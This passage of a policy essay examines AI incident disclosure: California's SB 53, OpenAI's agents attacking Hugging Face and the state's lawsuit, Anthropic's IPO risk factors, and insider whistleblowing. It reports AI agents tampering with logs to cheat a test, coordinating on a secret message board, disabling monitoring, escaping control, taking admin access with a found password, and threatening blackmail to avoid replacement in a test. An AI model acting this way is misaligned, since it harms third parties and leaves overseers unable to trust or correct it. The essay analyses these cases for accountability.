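| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight is the right kind of conduct, but there was no reported harm near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control that kills or injures someone | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was reported hurt | No |
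| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to draw this out, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents tried to deceive; the other conditions are open to argument | Arguable |

The first three kinds are easy to classify because legislators had narrowed the definition so that most incidents count only if they cause actual harm, but the fourth is much harder.

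The evidence of deception is strong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an outside inquiry that found agents tried to tamper with logs to cheat on their test. Developers use logs to see what their models did, so tampering with logs looks like a way to deceive the developer.

The next condition in SB 53 is that the deceptive behavior occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Mission Local describes the law more loosely, as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would exclude this one. The statute's narrower exemption may not apply, because OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, which is not obviously a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI.

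The remaining question is whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own words suggest that it did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of its services. An official could reasonably think that agents that cheat on a test are far from killing 50 people.

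The law also may not have covered the models involved. OpenAI says that a research model it used only internally carried out most of the attack. SB 53 applies to that model only if its training used more computing power than the law's threshold, and outsiders don't know how much it used.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so legislators could not check his conclusion against the reports' evidence of tampering. A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the office's position, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it doesn't explain how the office read the fourth category. The state was clearly right about the first three categories and may have been right about the fourth.

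SB 53 gave the state one other way to learn of the danger, through OpenAI's confidential summaries of the risk from internal use. Those summaries may have mentioned agents that strayed outside their tests, but the public can't see them to find out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

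Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack if Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. He told Mission Local that the bill could be triggered in several ways.

Wiener is probably right that the attack was more likely to be reportable under SB 1047 than under SB 53, but the text of SB 1047 does not make it certain. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of a developer's controls. Neither required anyone to be hurt, and developers would have had 72 hours to report. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure costing at least $500 million. OpenAI could have argued that this attack did not increase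 that risk, much as it could under the fourth category of SB 53.

The audits in SB 1047 might have mattered more than its reporting rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argues that the bill would have let California start setting up mandatory audits earlier and require companies to do more to prevent such incidents. An auditor who examined OpenAI's testing in the spring might have asked about the irregular activity in May. This is speculative because nobody knows how good the first auditors would have been.

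Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight members of Congress from California who had objected to the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna wants federal regulation instead. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Wiener was running for Congress when he made his claim, so he had a political interest in being proved right, and Newsom had an equally clear interest in defending his veto.

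### What OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, and to protect their systems better throughout a model's development.

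The request would fix an important gap, because the attack happened during an internal test, before OpenAI had noticed what its agents were doing. But it is narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could both get past an outsider's security and expose that outsider's confidential information. Heron, the hypothetical model that twice switched off its own monitoring program, would not meet this definition, because it harmed no third party. An agent that took over a public website without reading anything confidential might not meet it either.

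The wording that Engadget quotes also requires developers to monitor their models but doesn't mention reporting. A developer could find an incident and still have no new duty to tell Cal OES. To close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, legislators would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI may also benefit commercially from stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thinks the changes could protect OpenAI's lead by raising competitors' costs. OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gives it a reason to want rivals to bear similar costs, and a smaller company might find them harder to bear. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but it doesn't make monitoring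 a bad idea.

### OpenAI's account and the outside account

OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, had the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). The headline is accurate but does not mention that OpenAI's models were the attackers. The omission resembles softening, though OpenAI acknowledged its role in the body of the announcement.

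More details came out in stages. At the conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff revealed that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board. On 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement, the company published a 37-page technical report. The same day, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

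Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concentrates on how the agents behaved. Around 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. A company might prefer to leave such details vague, and the outside investigators made them easier to believe.

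They also agreed to substantial limits. According to Mission Local, OpenAI asked them not to investigate how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The inquiry covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though Fortune and Greenblatt report that OpenAI defined the incident as a shorter period, 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the irregular activity in May.

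Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful and more than readers of most system cards get, but it covers only material that the investigators had seen and wanted to publish. If investigators have agreed not to look at May, they will have no findings about May to redact. Limits on scope can keep more from the public than redactions do, and readers are less likely to notice them.

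Readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own report, in which the company admits to missed warnings, to learn what it knew and when. Calvin thought the outside investigators had done a good job but had said almost nothing about the company's organizational failures. OpenAI said in an update on 29 July that the outside assessment would inform its own technical report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it would be if two teams had worked independently.

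METR has since said that investigators in a fuller inquiry would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects this could take weeks or months, though a shorter first inquiry could establish the basic facts. One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash and suggested that legislators require it for serious incidents.

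In OpenAI's defense, no law required it to allow an outside investigation. A company that refused all such investigations would not have faced complaints that its terms were too strict.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning a danger or obstruction that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

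Neither claim is a direct claim under SB 53. Cal OES had said that the attack was below the reporting threshold, so it would have been awkward for the state to sue OpenAI for failing to report it. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Bonta would have had to show that OpenAI's promises about secure testing were about catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law has no such condition, and it requires proof only that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that the company intended to deceive.

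Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

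California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, which could make the total penalty far larger. But the lawsuit matters more than the penalties for learning what OpenAI knew, because the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath if the case goes ahead.

In the deception claim, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while it broke its own policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI has already conceded part of this. According to NPR, it admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

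The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A company that misses such signs may sincerely but mistakenly promise that its tests are secure, while one that sees them and repeats the promise is misleading people. The Unfair Competition Law may not require the court to decide between the two, but the difference matters to anyone asking whether OpenAI said less than it knew.

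The complaint also cites OpenAI's later disclosures against it. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is very close to what Heron did, and OpenAI published it though it had no clear duty to.

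*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, from CBS News, reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which allegedly told his office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor or may never have affected an outsider. OpenAI allegedly refused to give the state the details that would settle this, and Bonta's office said the company had not answered its "detailed questions".

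In a statement quoted by Smalley, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. The company pointed to its technical report, the outside report it commissioned, its notices to affected organizations, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for finding and disclosing misbehavior by its models. OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80 in the statements quoted in the press.

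OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, its responsibility for it and the missed warnings. The claims that it deceived the public, knowingly put people in danger and obstructed the investigation remain allegations. The obstruction charge is not clear-cut, because 47 days is not long to answer a broad subpoena. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a lawsuit, so OpenAI's first formal answer was not due before mid-December.

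### What a count of incidents can show

The investigation produced a rare estimate of how much a developer had disclosed. California alleges that OpenAI made only 27 of the incidents public, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report. If the total was just over 80, OpenAI disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew of.

This fraction should be read with caution because OpenAI and the state may count incidents differently, and the company may still have been reviewing some of them. OpenAI had been adding to its public list, and in September it disclosed six more cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behavior, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. But NPR confirms the general pattern, reporting that the figure of 80 exceeds both what OpenAI had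 disclosed and what outside researchers had found.

There is no comparable fraction for Anthropic, Google or Meta. An incident appears in the public record only if somebody detects it and somebody discloses it, so a developer can look safe because it has few incidents, because it looks for them badly or because it keeps quiet. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents, detects 80 of them and publishes 60. Another has 300, detects 30 and publishes 5. The public will probably conclude that the second developer is safer, although it had three times as many incidents.

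OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out has some merit, because the state's case draws partly on reports the company published voluntarily. Its competitors will have noticed, and if voluntary reports mainly give prosecutors evidence, companies have a reason to look less closely for problems or publish less. The argument has limits, because OpenAI could hardly have kept an attack on another company secret for long, and a rule that protected every voluntary disclosure would let a company escape any penalty for recklessness by disclosing it.

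The figures can't show a trend either. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents like these to become more frequent as models improve. If more incidents are reported in 2027, the cause could be more capable models, better monitoring or greater honesty, and only the first would be bad news. To tell these causes apart, officials would need every developer to use the same definition of an incident and to report how many agents it ran, for how long, and what share of their activity it monitored.

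The first yearly summary from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), due in 2027, will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed under SB 53. The state has said the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify, so the first official count could be zero for a year in which one developer alone admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

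## What companies tell investors

Investors can sue a company that sold them shares using a false or incomplete offering document, without waiting for an attorney general to act. This gives them a stronger legal claim to full information than SB 53 gives the public. Anthropic had to write an offering document in 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

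### What the securities rules require

Before an IPO, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, usually on Form S-1. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, revised in 2020, governs the statement's risk factors section. The company must discuss the "material factors" that make its shares a risky investment and explain concisely how each one affects the company or the shares. The rule discourages listing risks that would apply to any company, and companies that include them must put them at the end under a separate heading. A risk section longer than 15 pages needs a summary of at most two pages. The rule does not require companies to say how likely each risk is.

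The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. This test is less suited to catastrophes than it may seem, because magnitude means the effect on the investment, and shareholders can't lose more than they paid.

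Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, is worth $100 billion, and each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company and kill a million people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, but shareholders' expected loss is $100 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the company's value, which many of them would ignore.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement contains a false material fact, or leaves out one that the rules require or that readers need so that the rest doesn't mislead them. It deals with omission more directly than SB 53 does. Investors don't have to prove intent. An honest mistake is no defense for the company, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability if they investigated with reasonable care.

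The potential liability is also much larger. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors cannot recover more than the offering price under Section 11, so total damages cannot exceed about $81.3 billion, which is more than 80,000 times SB 53's largest fine for a single violation. Actual awards are far smaller, partly because a company can reduce them by showing that something other than the misleading disclosure made the shares fall.

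A 1995 law protects companies from private lawsuits over their forecasts if the forecasts carry meaningful warnings, but it excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. Courts separately apply a similar doctrine, under which specific warnings can defeat a claim that a forecast misled investors, so a company preparing an IPO still has a legal reason to describe its risks at length.

Two other lines of cases affect how companies word their warnings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. So a developer that stated a probability of catastrophe would have to be ready to defend its basis for the number. The Ninth Circuit has also held, in cases against Alphabet (2021) and Facebook (2023), that a company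 can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. The Ninth Circuit cases arose under a different antifraud rule, but lawyers drafting an S-1 are likely to keep them in mind.

If Heron's developer wrote in a filing that its models "may interfere with monitoring", investors could object that Heron had already done so twice. The company could reply that two harmless episodes wouldn't matter to a reasonable shareholder. That argument might succeed, in which case the public wouldn't learn about the episodes from the filing.

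### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1, and it published the S-1 on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, or 28 percent. In the filing by SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, risk factors take up 38 of more than 250 pages, at most 15 percent, according to an Associated Press report in Mint.

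Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Reading Anthropic's section at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours. But length alone is weak evidence of candor, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words with no risk of human extinction to explain. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, says that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

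In the most widely quoted sentence of its IPO filing, Anthropic describes a concern that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic attributes this concern to people both "within our organization" and outside it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". The passive voice matters because a statement that some people are concerned is true whatever Anthropic itself believes.

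Anthropic is more direct about relying on its own models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company says that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". If those models were misaligned (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend), they could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of future models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

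Accounts of the filing differ on blackmail. Mills reports a warning that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have already shown behavior resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK reports that the concern is about future systems and that Anthropic doesn't allege that Claude behaves this way now. Mills's version fits Anthropic's earlier publications better. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company reported testing the model in a fictional office where an engineer was about to replace it. The model could read emails suggesting that the engineer was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. In one version of the test it did so in 84 percent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't show how Claude behaves in ordinary use. Still, Anthropic had published the result, so it could hardly tell investors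 that such behavior was purely hypothetical.

Anthropic also warns in the filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders face the risk that the company might have to pay, but the warning also matters to people who will never own the shares, because there may be nobody able to compensate victims.

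According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also tells investors that its decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release are judgement calls, and that it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. This is honest, but it doesn't let readers tell a careful judgement from a careless one. Mills, CBS News and the Associated Press report neither a probability of catastrophe in the filing nor a figure for what Anthropic spends on safety. Accounting rules require a total for research and development but no separate figure for safety research. Anthropic does tell investors the size of its purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, which came to about $895.4 billion at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Without a safety figure for comparison, investors can't check how the company divides its money between making models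 more powerful and making them safe.

### The same risk in three documents

In 2026, Anthropic wrote for three audiences about using AI to build AI. In June it published an essay for the public, *When AI Builds Itself*. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, compares that essay with Anthropic's draft S-1 from the same week. In August Anthropic published a risk report, which is closer to a system card in its level of detail. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarizes the report.

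| | Public essay (June) | Risk report (August) | S-1 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | General public | Specialists and officials | Investors |
| How much code Claude writes | More than 80 percent of merged code | A "large majority" of merged code | "A large and growing share" |
| Effect on Anthropic's work | A typical engineer ships about eight times the daily output of 2024 | Research is significantly faster, but Anthropic does not believe it is twice as fast | Models "increasingly perform our research" |
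| What might follow | The world should keep the option to slow or pause development | Growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI | Progress may outrun Anthropic's ability to evaluate new models, which could harm its business |

The three accounts are consistent, but the quantities become vaguer from the essay to the S-1. A reader of the essay might conclude that research at Anthropic runs eight times as fast as before, while a reader of the risk report would learn that it is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Both accounts can be true, because an engineer can ship much more code without making discoveries faster by the same factor. The risk report probably has the fewest readers of the three, though it is the most useful for judging how close Anthropic is to losing control of its own research.

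The gap between the S-1 and public statements is wider for the risk of extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. Anthropic discloses in the filing that people "within our organization" had raised concerns, but a reader would probably not guess that the chief executive was one of them, or how high his estimate was. In September Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. The related sentence in the S-1, about systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", gives no timeframe.

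If Amodei's estimate is also Anthropic's, the S-1 softens it, though there are innocent explanations. The SEC asks how a danger affects the shares, while an essayist can discuss what the world should do about it. Amodei's range is his own guess, and the company may have no agreed estimate. Its directors would be liable for any number in the filing and would need a basis for it, but nobody has a good method for calculating the probability of extinction. Lawyers also prefer wording that will still be accurate if the facts change, such as "a large and growing share" instead of "80 percent".

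A less innocent explanation is that the company left out Amodei's estimate because it wanted a good price for its shares and feared that the number would dominate news coverage. It might also have wanted to avoid giving future plaintiffs a statement to quote. The omission was probably lawful whatever the motive, because courts judge an omission against the total mix of information available to investors, and his estimate was already public.

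Earlier drafts might help to separate these explanations. A company that uses the SEC's confidential review has to publish its earlier drafts before it starts marketing the shares, so readers can compare Anthropic's June draft with the October version. If lawyers replaced a number in the June draft with a vague phrase in October, that would be much better evidence of softening than a difference between the filing and an essay. The SEC also publishes its staff's letters questioning a company's wording, generally no earlier than 20 business days after an offering takes effect. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so any such letters would appear in mid-December at the earliest.

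### How other companies describe AI risk

OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June and said it hadn't decided when to go public, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. It appears not to have published a version by the start of December. When it does, it will have to decide how to describe incidents involving its agents, including their attack on Hugging Face. Investors may then get details that OpenAI has allegedly kept from California.

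Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft update their risk factors in each annual report. In the reports they filed in 2025, they discussed AI mainly as a source of legal liability, regulation, reputational damage and wasted investment. They warned of inaccurate or harmful output, biased systems and misuse, but gave mass casualties far less prominence than Anthropic does.

Whether a risk is material to shareholders depends on the company's size and the variety of its businesses, so two developers with equally dangerous models can properly disclose different amounts about them. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from Claude, so a serious accident could destroy it, while Alphabet would still have its advertising business. A 1995 law also protects forecasts in annual reports, so established companies have less to fear from making an optimistic one.

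Warnings about AI in companies' annual reports spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies and found that the share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. The researchers judged many of the disclosures generic or short of detail on what the company was doing about the risk. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, 72 percent disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023, according to the Conference Board.

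Most of these companies buy AI or build products with it and will never train a frontier model, so the studies offer little evidence about catastrophic risk. They show how fast a warning can become standard. If nearly three quarters of large companies mention AI as a danger, an investor learns very little when one more does. The results of *Whose Risks Count?* fit this pattern.

Studies of risk factors in general are more encouraging. Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing greater risks devote more of their reports to describing them, so the sections aren't pure boilerplate. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific these sections were by counting names, places, dates and amounts. They found that more specific sections produced stronger market reactions and helped analysts assess risk.

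A simple way to apply this to AI is to replace the company's name with a competitor's and check whether the sentence is still true. Anthropic's warning that criminals could use its models for cyberattacks would be true of any frontier developer. Mills reports an admission that is specific to Anthropic, that one of its models used a password it had discovered to take administrator control of an outside system.

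### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics suspect that developers exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". The State of AI describes talk of existential risk as having been, for years, an unusually easy way for the company to stand out from its competitors. Anthropic does sell itself partly on safety. According to Hindustan Times, its S-1 describes its way of handling AI risk as a "different approach from that of a typical company".

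Anthropic's founders say in a letter to prospective shareholders that they started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". A company can sincerely believe its warnings and also notice that they appeal to customers.

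When Anthropic was selling $81 billion of shares, it gave investors a vague sentence about other people's concerns instead of the chief executive's number. This counts against the charge that the warnings are mainly a way to raise the company's value, because then Anthropic should have made them most strongly during the sale. The warnings could still be marketing aimed at customers, recruits and politicians, since a company could be dramatic with them and cautious with investors, who can sue.

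A warning that cost the company money would be better evidence of sincerity. Itbb argues that one of Anthropic's safety positions has hurt the company, apparently referring to its dispute with the Pentagon. President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could cause it significant harm. The dispute shows that the company will give up some revenue for a principle, but that principle concerned what the government may do with Claude, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic honestly reports the chance of a catastrophe.

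Legal protection explains more of Anthropic's filing than marketing does. Direct Message News argues that the filing warns of extinction because securities law requires it. The law doesn't mention extinction, but Anthropic had little choice by October. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its staff had discussed the danger so openly that in September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included its own attempt at the risk factor. If Anthropic had omitted the warning and an accident had followed, plaintiffs would have quoted Amodei in court. A company whose executives had never discussed extinction could more easily have omitted it, so the law can give executives who want short risk factors a reason not to discuss the danger publicly.

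The shares closed on their first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price, despite the warnings. This is weak evidence that investors thought the danger was small, because the warnings weren't new and buyers had no reason to mark the shares down for them again. Share prices are also a poor measure of extinction risk. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's stock and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so that risk gives investors no reason to prefer one over the other.

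The public therefore can't learn from a prospectus how likely a catastrophe is. Readers can learn which dangers the company's lawyers thought a court might consider material, and sometimes facts the company had not published elsewhere. Anthropic is now listed, so it will have to update its risk factors in an annual report, first due in early 2027. Investors will then be able to see which risks the company used to describe as possible and now says have happened.

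Going public may also lead a company to disclose some incidents sooner. A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very likely qualify, even without the death or injury that SB 53 requires. However, the rule covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so it would not clearly apply if the company's AI agents broke into someone else's.

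## What insiders have said, and what stops them

Employees can compare a developer's published account of a risk with its internal one, and since 2024 a number of them have said publicly that AI companies discourage staff from talking about danger. Very few have pointed to a specific finding about catastrophic risk that a company left out or toned down, probably partly because of the rules that keep employees quiet.

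### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade anyone who signed it from mentioning that it existed. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. They became public only because a researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and described them to the news site Vox. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

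The OpenAI case is unusually well documented because the evidence is in contracts. Vox published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity, meaning equity an employee has fully earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had signed some of them. He said that OpenAI had never used this power and that he had not known about it. The company dropped the terms from its exit documents and released most former employees from their promises.

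In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws didn't help because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and outside experts, and for companies to promise not to punish people who went public if that channel failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was important.

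The letter did not identify any concealed test result, but Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tried out an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from a safety board the two companies shared. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and ask the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule bars companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to it, so such terms could be illegal even if the company's models were safe. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make these disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. It later published its internal policy on raising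 concerns, though employees still had to keep the company's secrets.

### The dispute over economic research

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its economic research group elsewhere in the company. Brundage wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. He did not accuse the company of suppressing a particular result.

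A sharper dispute involving the economic research group followed a year later. The economist Tom Cunningham left the group in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his internal farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. WIRED cited four sources who claimed that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. Gizmodo gives the example of data on the jobs AI might replace, and reports that at least two employees had quit over the conflict.

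OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). WIRED also described a message to staff in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was the one releasing the technology. Cunningham and Kwon therefore seem to agree that the team's role was changing, but they disagree about whether the change made its research less honest.

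There is less evidence than the number of articles suggests, because eWeek, Gizmodo and CleanTechnica all retell WIRED's report. Cunningham's message was written at the time, so it is stronger evidence than a later recollection. But unless somebody publishes the withheld studies, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held back sound findings or weak ones. The dispute was about jobs, so it doesn't show that OpenAI held back results on catastrophic risk. It does show how a company might do so, and a company has stronger security reasons for caution about those results.

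### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after a longer period at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X.

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He published no messages or test results to support the claim.

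Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon and that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

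Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's account of how worried insiders are, but it is some evidence against his claim that they soften their worries in public. Hubinger gave his estimate publicly and under his own name, as Amodei had done. Coxon's claim about softening better fits the guarded wording of Anthropic's prospectus.

Coxon also made narrower claims than the headlines suggest. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners". According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Mills calls him a whistleblower,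 though he disclosed no wrongdoing that Anthropic had hidden.

Money is unlikely to have motivated Coxon. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and he still holds equity in OpenAI, which he criticized just as harshly. This makes his account of what colleagues told him more credible, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

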